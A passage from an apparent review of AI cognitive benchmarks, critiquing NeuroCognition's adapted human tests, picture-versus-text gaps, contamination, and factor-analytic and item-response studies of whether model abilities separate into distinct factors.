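Haznitrama and colleagues built the NeuroCognition benchmark by adapting Raven's matrices, a test of spatial working memory and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The benchmark is a useful case because they also gave most of the adapted tests to people. They tested ten models, all from 2025: GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4.1 Fast, Grok 4 Fast, GLM-4.6V, GLM-4.5V and Qwen3-VL-235B.

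The picture version of Raven's matrices uses 140 puzzles from an existing computer-generated set, each shown as a single image with the grid and eight possible answers. The text version has 200 puzzles and replaces the figures with strings of characters. Its rules are based on properties of the strings, such as their length, the number of vowels or whether the characters are in order. For example, a row might contain strings of three, five and seven characters. The model either picks one of eight answers or writes the missing string, and the score is the share of puzzles it gets right.

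In the spatial working memory test, the computer hides a token in one of several boxes, and the solver opens boxes one at a time to find it. Another token then appears in a box that has not yet held one, and this continues until every box has had its turn. The easy version has 8 boxes and one kind of token. The hard version has 12 boxes and two kinds, so the solver must find 24 tokens within 144 guesses. The score is

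score = (tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

An avoidable error is reopening a box the solver already knows is empty, opening one that can hold no more tokens, or naming one that doesn't exist. A solver that finds 18 of 24 tokens in 100 valid guesses, with 20 avoidable errors, scores 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test asks the solver to match a card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. The solver is told whether each match was right and has to work out from this which property counts. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. The easy version has six rules in succession, and the hard version has eight and adds background colour as a property to match. The score for each rule is 5 divided by the number of guesses it took, or zero if the solver never completed it. The final score is the average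 over all the rules.

A perfect score of 1 is almost impossible on this scale. A solver who follows the instructions keeps using the old rule until it fails, so each rule change leads to at least one wrong guess, and the best likely score for any rule after the first is 5/6. This limits the average on the easy version to about (1 + 5 × 5/6) / 6 = 0.86. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.86 on that version with pictures, and people averaged 0.79. Both scores are close to the maximum, so the test can be used to identify weak solvers but can barely rank strong ones.

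The human samples are small. Eleven people took the memory and card tests, and nine took the text matrices, with 15 puzzles in each answer format. For the picture matrices, Haznitrama and colleagues used a human average of 81.4% from an earlier study.

### Pictures and text

On all three tests, models did better with text than with pictures. People seemed to show the opposite pattern on the matrices, averaging 81% with pictures and 43% (multiple choice) or 44% (written answers) with text. The best model on the picture matrices, Qwen3-VL, scored 49%, while GPT-5 scored 28% and both Grok models scored 10%, no better than guessing.

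The text and picture puzzles are hard to compare directly because they have different rules and were solved by different people. A puzzle about the number of vowels in a string may be hard for people because counting letters is tedious, not because it is in text. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that both versions measure fluid intelligence because fluid intelligence, by definition, does not depend on format. But a definition is not evidence of convergent validity. Testing for that would require the same people to take both versions.

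The memory test makes a better comparison because the task is the same in every format. These are the scores on the hard version:

| | Text only | Picture only | Picture and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from memory | 0.838 | 0.891 | 0.845 |
| People, with a record of their moves | 0.970 | 0.957 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.631 | 0.989 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.000 | 0.793 | 0.963 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.980 | 0.622 | 0.480 |
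| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.866 | 0.005 | 0.265 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.760 | 0.135 | 0.016 |

GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when text accompanied the pictures. It found all 24 tokens either way, so the whole difference came from avoidable errors, which fell from about 38 per run to fewer than one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL, however, scored lower with the added text.

For the stronger models, difficulty seeing the state of the game explains the scores better than difficulty manipulating that information. Choosing the next box takes the same reasoning in every format, yet five of the ten models scored at least 0.98 with text alone, slightly above the average for people who could see a record of their moves. These scores make it hard to accept Haznitrama and colleagues' conclusion that people struggle to remember while models struggle to manipulate information they already have. The researchers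 point out that the text adds no new information about the state of the game, but it reports the result of each guess in words, so the model no longer has to read it from a picture.

The answer format changes along with the input. In the text-only version, the solver names a box by its number, and no model named a box that didn't exist. With pictures, the solver gives a box's coordinates on a grid. On the hard version, o4-mini gave coordinates where there was no box on about 110 of its 144 guesses, even with text added. Printing numbers on the boxes in the picture would show how much of the difficulty comes from using coordinates.

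The benchmark's error analysis separates failures of "grounding", such as naming a nonexistent box, from failures of the intended ability, such as reopening an empty one. The weaker models made more grounding errors, and the stronger ones made more errors in the intended ability. The distinction is sensible but probably understates problems with vision. A model that misreads a box's position may choose one it has already opened, which is counted as a failure to keep track.

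On the card test, most of the weaker models' errors with pictures came after they had found the right rule. They either drifted away from it or returned to a rule that the feedback had already excluded. Qwen3-VL had this problem with text too. On the easy text version, once it had made three correct matches in a row under a rule, it got 77% of its later matches wrong.

Haznitrama and colleagues also ranked the ten versions of the memory and card tests by score. The rankings for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had correlations of 0.72 and 0.79 with people's rankings, about as high as the typical correlation between two people. They interpret this as a sign that these two models share some structure with human cognition. But the scoring formulas alone would produce much of this agreement. People scored higher on all six memory versions than on any of the four card versions, and a flawless solver would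 too, because the card score can hardly exceed 0.86.

The text-only test also poses a problem for the four-level scheme because it isn't spatial. Its boxes are numbered but have no positions. Even in the picture version, a box's position doesn't affect whether it makes sense to open it. By the definitions in the previous section, the test belongs at the sequential level, as a test of state tracking.

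### What the move history replaces

People who take the original memory test must remember which boxes they have opened. A model retains nothing between turns, so Haznitrama and colleagues included the full history of moves in its input. They divide working memory into maintenance (holding information in mind) and manipulation (selecting it, updating it and acting on it). They claim that including the history removes only the need for maintenance, so the test still targets the same underlying ability.

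When the 11 participants were also given the history, their average score rose from 0.900 to 0.981, recovering about four-fifths of the points they had lost. The gains were largest on the hard versions, and participants blamed their earlier errors on forgetting. This is good evidence that the history removes most of the memory demand for people.

But it is also evidence that the test no longer measures the same construct. If people lose most of their points by forgetting, then memory probably accounts for much of the difference between high and low scorers on the original test. Haznitrama and colleagues cite research linking the original test to autism and the risk of psychosis. Those findings concern people who had to remember the boxes, so they may not apply to a version on which nearly everyone scores close to 1. The adapted test still measures a real skill, keeping track of a changing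 state from a written record, but "working memory" is a misleading name for it.

The history also requires the model to find the relevant moves in a long text and work out which ones still matter. Haznitrama and colleagues describe this as replacing maintenance with long-context reading. A low score could therefore mean that the model read the history badly or used the information badly.

In one experiment, they gave eight models automatic notes that summarised the current state. On the hard text version, the average change was not statistically significant, which they say they expected because the history already took care of memory. But GLM-4.5V rose from 0.54 to 0.85, GLM-4.6V from 0.57 to 0.80 and o4-mini from 0.81 to 0.94, while the four models that had started highest all fell slightly. Models near the maximum have little room to improve, so the average over all eight is a poor measure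 of how the notes affected the models that were struggling.

Even these large gains are uncertain, because each model had only three runs. Notes save the model from reading the history and also do some of the updating for it, and either effect could explain the gains. Haznitrama and colleagues chose not to supply a summary in the main test because it would have done some of the updating. Notes can also cause new mistakes. One model saw "Opened boxes: 12", which meant that box 12 had been opened, and at first thought that twelve boxes had been opened.

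A more direct check would be to pause the game occasionally and ask the model which boxes it has opened since the last token appeared. If it lists them correctly and then reopens one, it has trouble using the information. If the list is wrong, it has trouble reading the history.

The claim is more convincing for the card test, where the current rule never appears in the history and the solver still has to infer it. People gained less from the history on this test, an average of 0.056 compared with 0.082 on the memory test. But the notes for the card test listed which properties each chosen card had matched and whether the match was correct. On the picture version, this gives the model information it would otherwise have to extract from the images, so any benefit could come from skipping that step.

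These models are therefore compared more fairly with the 0.981 that people scored with the history than with the 0.900 they scored from memory. A model that scores 0.93 would beat the average person on the original test but score below the average person doing the same task as the model.

### Answer format, instructions and repeated runs

Haznitrama and colleagues reported the effect of answer format on the text matrices for three models:

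| | Chooses from eight answers | Writes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| People | 43.0% | 44.4% |

GPT-5 ranks last of the three models in one format and first in the other. With 200 puzzles, its change in score is small enough to be chance, but the drops for Claude and Grok are not. Lucky guesses explain part of those drops. If Claude knew the answer to a share *k* of the puzzles and guessed among eight options on the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/8 = 0.56, so *k* is about 0.50. Guessing would account for about 6 points of Claude's 17.5-point drop. Claude may also have ruled out wrong options without fully working out the rule, or found the rule but failed to build a string that obeyed it.

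A written answer also needs a marking rule. In NeuroCognition, a program accepts any string that meets the stored rules for the missing cell. One puzzle required five lowercase vowels and four capital letters. GPT-5 decided that the answer needed six vowels and wrote "aeiOuEsTH", which has six vowels and four capitals but only four lowercase vowels. Haznitrama and colleagues treat this as getting the counts right but the logic wrong. GPT-5 seems instead to have inferred a slightly different rule, and someone marking only the final string could not tell whether the error came from reasoning or counting.

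Models have settings with no human equivalent, such as how long they may reason before answering. When Haznitrama and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in four models, the models scored higher on the multiple-choice text matrices. They suggest that long reasoning gave the wrong options more chance to mislead the models. For the main matrix results, they had turned reasoning off for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast, which otherwise used up their output limits. Comparing those two models with the other eight therefore mixes differences in ability with differences in settings. Hints about the kinds of rule to look for made no significant difference on average.

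Repeated runs matter more when testing models than in most human tests, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs of the easy picture version of the memory test, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so another three runs could easily have given a quite different average. Haznitrama and colleagues attribute the spread to inconsistency in the model. But some of it must be luck, since the program generated a new game for each run, and a solver may find a token on the first guess or the eighth. Repeating the same games would show how much of the spread comes from the model.

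Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests newer models on 161 questions about scientific images, asking each question three times and letting the models use tools to inspect the images. As of early November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 103 questions (64%) answered correctly all three times, two more than GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis found that models that solved a similar number of questions at least once could differ greatly in how many they solved all three times. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

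Evaluators should report more than the average score, because the average doesn't show whether a model gets the same questions right every time. Suppose one model always answers the same 80% of questions correctly, and another has an independent 80% chance of answering correctly on each attempt at any question. Both average 80%, but if each question is asked three times, the first model gets all three attempts right on 80% of questions and the second on only about 51% (0.8³).

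### Prior exposure to the items

A test of fluid reasoning is invalid if the solver has seen the problems before. AI models are trained on vast amounts of text that may include published tests, answer keys and discussions of both, a problem researchers call contamination.

A model may know how a test works even if it has never seen the particular items. The instructions in NeuroCognition name each test and describe Raven's matrices as a non-verbal intelligence test. A model that has read about the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test could know that the rule changes after a run of correct answers. The instructions also include a warning that the rule may change, but people in the study received a similar warning, so the comparison is fair in that respect. It would still be safer to leave out the name of the test.

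The usual remedy for memorised answers is to produce new items. The memory and card tests generate new games for each run, and a program generates the text matrices. *INTUIT*, by Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues, tests common-sense reasoning with procedurally generated short stories about physical and social situations. It compared 147 people with four OpenAI models, and the people generally did better. Generated items rule out memorised answers, but a model may still have been trained on many problems of the same type.

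*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) combines adapted and new material in a set of 1,391 visual puzzles. Some of the 788 abstract puzzles come from public aptitude and civil-service exams, with changes to the shapes, counts or orientation but not to the rule. The other 603 puzzles use realistic images and have questions written for the benchmark. Most models did better on these newly written puzzles. Contamination alone would produce the opposite result, but this doesn't rule contamination out, because the two sets may differ in difficulty. A proper check needs pairs of old and new puzzles that use the same rule and are equally difficult for people.

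### Separating seeing from reasoning

The gap between text and pictures in NeuroCognition raises a problem for any visual test of reasoning. A model that answers wrongly may have misread the picture, or it may have read it correctly and failed to find the rule. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two failures by splitting the task into stages. First, a model describes each picture in words without seeing the others, so no description can reveal what the pictures have in common. Then a model receives the whole puzzle with the descriptions added and has to solve it.

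Wang and colleagues used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a reduced version of the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, and Bongard-LOGO consists of computer-drawn Bongard problems. In ACRE, the solver works out which objects activate a board. The researchers tested GPT-4o on Mini-ARC and Bongard-LOGO, and LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker open model, on ACRE.

| | Standard test | With the model's own descriptions |
|---|---|---|
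| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

The most persuasive result came from ACRE, where the score rose to 82.5% when GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and LLaVA-1.5 still did the reasoning. This was close to the 93.0% GPT-4o scored alone. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently reason well enough to solve most of these puzzles when given accurate descriptions of the pictures.

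Wang and colleagues also read the models' explanations and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. They conclude that about 80% of failures come from perception. This method undercounts reasoning errors, because a puzzle the model misreads counts only as a perception error, even if its reasoning would also have failed. In their Mini-ARC sample, GPT-4o made 39 perception errors and 5 reasoning errors in the standard test. With descriptions, perception errors fell to 24 but reasoning errors rose to 13, so it solved only 7 more puzzles. At least on these puzzles, perception errors had hidden a weakness in reasoning. GPT-4o still failed about 80% of the full set with descriptions.

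Wang and colleagues also told the model to look for things that people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes, when writing the descriptions. They regard this purely as help with perception. But choosing which features to describe is arguably part of solving an abstract puzzle, since the rule is much easier to find in a list of objects than in a list of coloured squares. Both models are now old, so the 80% figure should not be applied to current ones.

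Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues applied a related method to newer models. They selected 209 of their realistic puzzles and checked that each had a written description revealing neither the rule nor the answer. Each model had to describe the puzzle and solve it in the same response. GPT-5.2 then judged the model's description against the checked one, and its judgments agreed with human annotators' 92.8% of the time.

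They emphasise that even the strongest models got 9–12% of the puzzles wrong after describing them correctly, so accurate description is not enough. The published percentages also make it possible to work out how often models answered correctly after a faulty description:

| | Right answers after a correct description | Right answers after a faulty description |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 13 of 25 (52%) | 43 of 184 (23%) |
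| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90 of 130 (69%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 of 193 (91%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 163 of 179 (91%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 156 of 177 (88%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |

For the three older models, a faulty description usually went with a wrong answer. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026, a faulty description made no difference to accuracy, so the method works worst on the models that evaluators most want to understand. These two models may have seen details that they left out of their descriptions, or the judge may have rejected descriptions over details that didn't matter. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that a failed description is not a reliable signal and that a model may do much of its reasoning before it writes the description.

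Given the verified description, a model does not have to rely on its own. This raised LLaVA's accuracy by 10 to 42 points depending on the type of puzzle, Qwen's by 4 to 28, and GPT-4o's by only 2 to 6. With the description, GPT-4o still missed between 10% and 17% of the puzzles. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gains may come from having text to work with rather than from correcting what the model saw. They did not run this experiment on the two newest models.

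Written descriptions are also least useful at the spatial level, where the four-level scheme needs them most. The 209 puzzles exclude rotation and three-dimensional visualisation because a description would either lose spatial detail or give away the answer. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports a similar concern from researchers who built another visual benchmark, BabyVision. They attribute models' failures to a "verbalization bottleneck", in which models convert what they see into language before reasoning about it. If that is right, giving a model a description repeats the conversion that caused the problem. It is better here to keep the picture and change how hard it is to see, as Rim and colleagues did by giving identical objects distinct colours.

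Another option is to let the model manipulate the picture. With a tool that could crop, zoom and rotate images and run code, OpenAI's o3 improved from 40.2% to 91.8% on rotation puzzles with realistic images. The higher score is useful to a buyer whose system will have such tools. But a model that can run a program to rotate an image and compare the result with each option may not need the ability to imagine rotation, so the score doesn't measure the same thing as a human rotation test.

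### Results for newer models

The complete set of 1,391 puzzles shows how much the choice of pictures can affect a score. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested 21 models, including three from 2026 that they call frontier models. Twenty people each solved 30 puzzles. The averages below give equal weight to five types of puzzle, and rotation is one of the five:

| | Abstract, average | Realistic, average | Abstract, rotation | Realistic, rotation |
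|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 other models | 26.8% | 41.3% | 25.8% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.3% | 78.2% | 55.1% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 35.1% |
| People | 90.3% | 97.7% | 93.3% | 98.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did best of these models on the abstract rotation puzzles but by far the worst of the three frontier models on the realistic ones. The two sets define the category the same way, but their puzzles aren't matched on individual rules or difficulty, so the table can't show whether the realistic images caused the drop. The results do show that a single set of rotation puzzles isn't enough to support a score for rotation, let alone for spatial ability.

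For models from late 2026, the most relevant visual results come from Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark that the company Elorian built with Scale AI. It includes a human baseline, though it is not adapted from a human test. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) describes its subject as intuitive visual reasoning, which lies between perceiving a scene and working through a problem step by step. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes 522 questions about images and short videos, such as which way the wind is blowing a flag or whether two more books would fit on a shelf. It reports that people scored 93.1%, GPT-6 Astra 53.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 44.6%. Scale Labs lists Gemini 4 Argon slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra, at 55.4%, but the margins of error overlap.

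| | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cause | 97.0% | 58.2% | 44.0% |
| Physical and spatial logic | 94.9% | 53.6% | 44.9% |
| Social understanding | 89.1% | 46.1% | 34.8% |
| Abstract and contextual inference | 89.2% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

The questions are open-ended, and an answer counts only if it satisfies every point the human writers specified. This prevents lucky guesses among options, but it makes the score depend on how strictly the writers set those points. One question asks from which side of a painting a traveller entered. The accepted answer is the bottom edge, but three leading models said the lower-left side on every attempt. The models may have failed to trace the path, or a more lenient marker might have accepted their answer. Other errors are clearer, such as when all three models said the wind was blowing from right to left in a picture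 where it blows the flag towards the camera.

The gap between people and models is far too large for strict marking alone to explain, and it shows that visual tests can still be hard for models that do extremely well on text. A low score can't establish the further claim in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* that intuitive visual reasoning is a distinct dimension of visual intelligence. A model that misjudges the folds of a flag gets the same mark as one that identifies them correctly but draws the wrong conclusion.

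Models that score similarly on one benchmark can also score very differently on another. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are almost tied on Humanity's Sixth Sense, at 30.5% and 30.0%, but 24 points apart on the abstract puzzles in VRIQ. Both tests involve visual reasoning, but finding out whether they measure a common ability requires looking at how scores on them vary across many models.

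## Testing whether the abilities separate in model scores

Researchers can test whether abilities separate in models by applying factor analysis to a table of scores, much as they do with people. Each row is a model and each column is a test.

### From a table of scores to a number of factors

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compiles benchmark scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

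Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, starts here by rescaling each benchmark's scores to have variance 1, so the five benchmarks have a total variance of 5. It then finds the weighted combination of the five scores that varies most from model to model. This combination is the first component, and its variance is its eigenvalue. The next component is the combination that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on. Krakauer's eigenvalues were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, so the first component accounts for 4.50 / 5 = 90% of the variance.

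The researcher then has to decide how many components to keep. Kaiser's rule is to keep those with eigenvalues above 1, since a component with a lower eigenvalue accounts for less variance than a single test. Random scores can also produce eigenvalues above 1, especially with few models, so many researchers prefer parallel analysis. They generate random tables of the same size and keep a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data would usually give.

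Kaiser's rule kept one component here, but it could not have kept more. The five eigenvalues must add up to 5, and the first was 4.50, so the other four totaled only about 0.50 and none could reach the rule's cutoff of 1. When the general factor is this strong, the rule can't detect a second factor in a small set of tests even if one exists. Parallel analysis has much the same weakness.

After choosing the number of factors, the researcher looks at the loadings to see which tests go with which factor. Finally, the researcher removes the general factor and examines the remaining correlations. If two spatial tests in different formats still correlate, but a spatial test and a sequential test don't, the data support a separate spatial ability.

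### One factor in 156 models

Haznitrama and colleagues did the first part of this with 156 models and ten benchmarks, using scores published by Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark loaded heavily on it:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 0.926 |
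| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.922 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 0.861 |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 0.834 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 0.825 |
| τ-Bench | Helping a user by means of software tools | 0.818 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 0.768 |

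GPQA Diamond tests science and LiveCodeBench tests programming, but their factor loadings predict a correlation of 0.943 × 0.926 = 0.87 between their scores. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that many benchmarks measure the same underlying construct.

For these ten benchmarks, that is a fair conclusion. Three of them involve programming, so the analysis could have found a separate programming factor, but it didn't. None of the ten tests spatial reasoning, so the analysis provides no evidence about whether spatial ability is separate.

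Haznitrama and colleagues also looked for abilities outside the general factor. Scores on their picture version of Raven's matrices correlated 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, but only 0.09 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. This looks like good evidence of convergent and discriminant validity.

The correlation of 0.87 comes from only six models, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.20 to 0.99. The correlation also depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2 while the other five scored between 4.9% and 9.9%. Without that model, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.65, which is not statistically significant for five models.

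The six models also exclude Qwen3-VL, which scored highest of the ten on the picture matrices, because it had no ARC-AGI-2 score. The 0.09 correlation probably includes it, since the paper's other comparison with the benchmark average used all ten models. If so, the two correlations cover different sets of models, which may explain some of the gap between them.

Two other predicted pairs had weaker correlations. The hard text version of the memory test correlated 0.43 with a test in which models receive a question and its supporting passages one word at a time. The hard text version of the card test correlated 0.24 with a test of switching between tasks. With ten models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that the outside tests demand less of the relevant ability. For the memory test, a simpler explanation is that half of the models were close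 to the maximum and so hardly differed from one another.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Kearns reviews two early studies with different results. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors, while *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found a general factor.

The 2023 study analysed the scores of 29 models on 34 tasks and grouped the tasks under three factors. One factor covered text prediction, another covered mathematical and inductive reasoning, and the third, "comprehension", covered a mixture that included factual knowledge, common sense and some deduction. The three factors fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 0.90 is usually the minimum for an acceptable fit. The estimates also can't be very stable, because the study had fewer models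 than tasks.

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and cut them to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. They tried to group the tests by CHC abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. The statistical model that fit had a general factor accounting for 65.6% of the variance and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The failed grouping matters as much as the general factor for anyone applying a human taxonomy to AI tests.

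The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the comprehension factor in the 2023 study correlated 0.43 with the text-prediction factor and 0.51 with the reasoning factor. An analyst could place a general factor above all three, much as Malanchini and colleagues did with their three spatial factors. Ilić and Gignac instead specified a general factor that loaded directly on every test, which represents what the tests share as a separate factor.

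The choice of tests also affected which factors appeared. The 2023 study included several tasks that involved predicting raw text, and these formed their own factor. Ilić and Gignac's leaderboard contained only question sets, so that factor could not appear.

Later analyses have mostly found a dominant first factor. (The shares below are not strictly comparable, because some come from factor analysis and others from principal components.)

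| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues (2024) | 77 | 7 | About 80% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

According to Kearns, Ruan and colleagues best predicted how models would do on new tasks when they used three components instead of one. The second and third components together accounted for only about 17% of the variance, so even small components can evidently contain useful information.

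Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. In the 2023 study, the comprehension factor correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the usual measure of size), so size accounts for about half of its variation. Size accounted for only 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Parameter counts are a crude measure of scale, since models of the same size may have had very different amounts of training. Even so, much of the variation in both factors could reflect something other than size.

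Kearns's solution is a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences its abilities and its abilities influence its scores, with some measurement error. This approach removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' method. This suggests that separate abilities may be easier to see after accounting for size. However, the method needs parameter counts, which the developers of many leading models don't publish.

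The general factor still appears in newer models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analysed frontier models and found that the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, well above the parallel analysis threshold of 1.79.

*AGC-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in creativity. Across 83 models and six creative domains, one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance, and for 76.8% after the researchers removed the influence of a fluid-reasoning score. They conclude that creativity is more than fluid reasoning.

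The small drop has another possible explanation. If all six domains correlate equally with one another, the published eigenvalues imply that each correlates only about 0.45 with the fluid-reasoning score. Removing that score would therefore leave most of the general factor in place, including any effect of model size. Creativity may be partly separate from general ability in these models, or the fluid-reasoning score may be a poor measure of general ability.

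### Scoring individual questions

Benchmark totals can hide differences among the questions that make them up. Item response theory avoids this by estimating each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With two abilities, the usual form is

log-odds of a correct answer = a₁ × ability 1 + a₂ × ability 2 − b

Here b reflects the question's difficulty, and a₁ and a₂ show how strongly it depends on each ability. If a₁ is near zero and a₂ is large, the question measures ability 2.

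*BenchMIRT*, released by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in September 2026, applies this method to 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten test safety, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. The researchers did not give the program these labels. It found two dominant dimensions, corresponding to reasoning and safety, and the same two appeared each time the researchers repeated the analysis.

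Some questions measured something other than their label. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark, correlated mostly with reasoning. One BBQ question describes a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who is who as well as avoid a stereotype about age. Scores on WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge, also correlated mostly with reasoning, but negatively. Models that reasoned better scored lower because the benchmark gives credit for not supplying the answer.

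These results show that models' scores can separate into more than one dimension. But a model's safety score depends largely on what its developers trained it to refuse, so it is closer to a measure of propensity than of ability. Ai2 reports no comparable split within reasoning, although the six benchmarks include mathematics and graduate-level science.

Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, looked for differences within reasoning more directly. Their benchmark has 820 original problems in seven categories, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, and "spatial and intuitive" problems. They tested 53 configurations, most of which were a model at a particular level of reasoning effort, and estimated an overall ability for each. They then estimated each configuration's ability from each category alone, using the same question parameters.

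The category scores mostly moved together. Overall scores spanned about three logits (units of log-odds), but a configuration's score in one category was usually within a few tenths of a logit of its overall score. Some configurations did better in one category than overall, such as Muse Spark on spatial problems and Claude Opus 4.6 on reasoning about time. Patel and colleagues don't regard the category scores as measures of separable skills.

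The 615 public and 205 private problems are supposed to measure the same thing, yet a configuration's scores on the two sets differed by a median of about 0.13 logits, and by about 0.45 or more for one configuration in twenty. An average category has only 117 problems, so its scores should vary at least as much by chance. Many of the apparent strengths and weaknesses are only a few tenths of a logit, which is no larger than the difference between two sets of similar problems.

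This result doesn't prove that reasoning abilities are inseparable in models. Patel and colleagues designed the problems to require several kinds of reasoning at once, which makes similar category scores likely. Another language model assigned each problem to a category by choosing its main demand. The statistical model also assumes a single ability, and the analysis didn't compare it with one that assumes several.

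One result does suggest that the categories differ, because extra reasoning effort helped more in some than in others. Raising effort from low to medium increased the average ability estimate by 0.42 logits on spatial and intuitive problems, but by only 0.17 on constraint-satisfaction problems. Raising it from medium to high added 0.26 on logical problems and about half as much on spatial ones. If every category measured the same ability and nothing else, extra reasoning should raise all the estimates equally. However, the gains could also depend on how much reasoning a problem needs, regardless of its category.

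### A trap in removing general strength

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) tests models that generate videos. Each model receives a picture and an instruction, such as to move a dot through a maze to a key and then a door, and must produce a video of the solution. The suite sorts its tasks into perception, transformation, spatiality, abstraction and knowledge. The researchers compared scores on these five abilities across nine models after removing the effect of each model's general strength.

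Knowledge correlated with spatiality at 0.461 and with perception at −0.757. The paper relates the first result to brain cells that represent locations and may also help to organise concepts. It interprets the second as a sign that models trade one ability off against another. But most of the correlations would have been negative even without such a trade-off.

In the opening example, both models averaged 7 out of 10, so subtracting the average leaves Model A with +3, −4, 0 and +1, and Model B with +2, +2, −5 and +1. Each set adds up to zero. A model that scores above its own average on one ability must score below it on another, so the leftover scores must be negatively correlated overall.

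The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose there are *k* abilities whose leftover scores all have variance σ², and let *r* be the average correlation between two of them. The leftovers always add up to zero, so the variance of their sum is zero too. That variance consists of the *k* separate variances plus a covariance for each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs:

0 = *k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*σ²

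Solving for *r* gives

*r* = −1 / (*k* − 1)

With five abilities, the average correlation must be −0.25. With the four levels of the running example, it would be −0.33.

For each ability in the video suite, the researchers fitted a straight line predicting a model's score on that ability from its mean score over all samples, and kept the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted scores. This gives nearly the same result as subtracting the average, because the overall mean is a weighted average of the five ability scores. A line predicting the overall mean from itself leaves no residual, so each model's five residuals, weighted the same way, must add up to zero. The average correlation is exactly −0.25 only if the five abilities have equal weights and equal residual variances. Here the abilities have different numbers of tasks, but the average should still be close to −0.25.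 The paper discusses eight of the ten correlations, and their average is −0.25.

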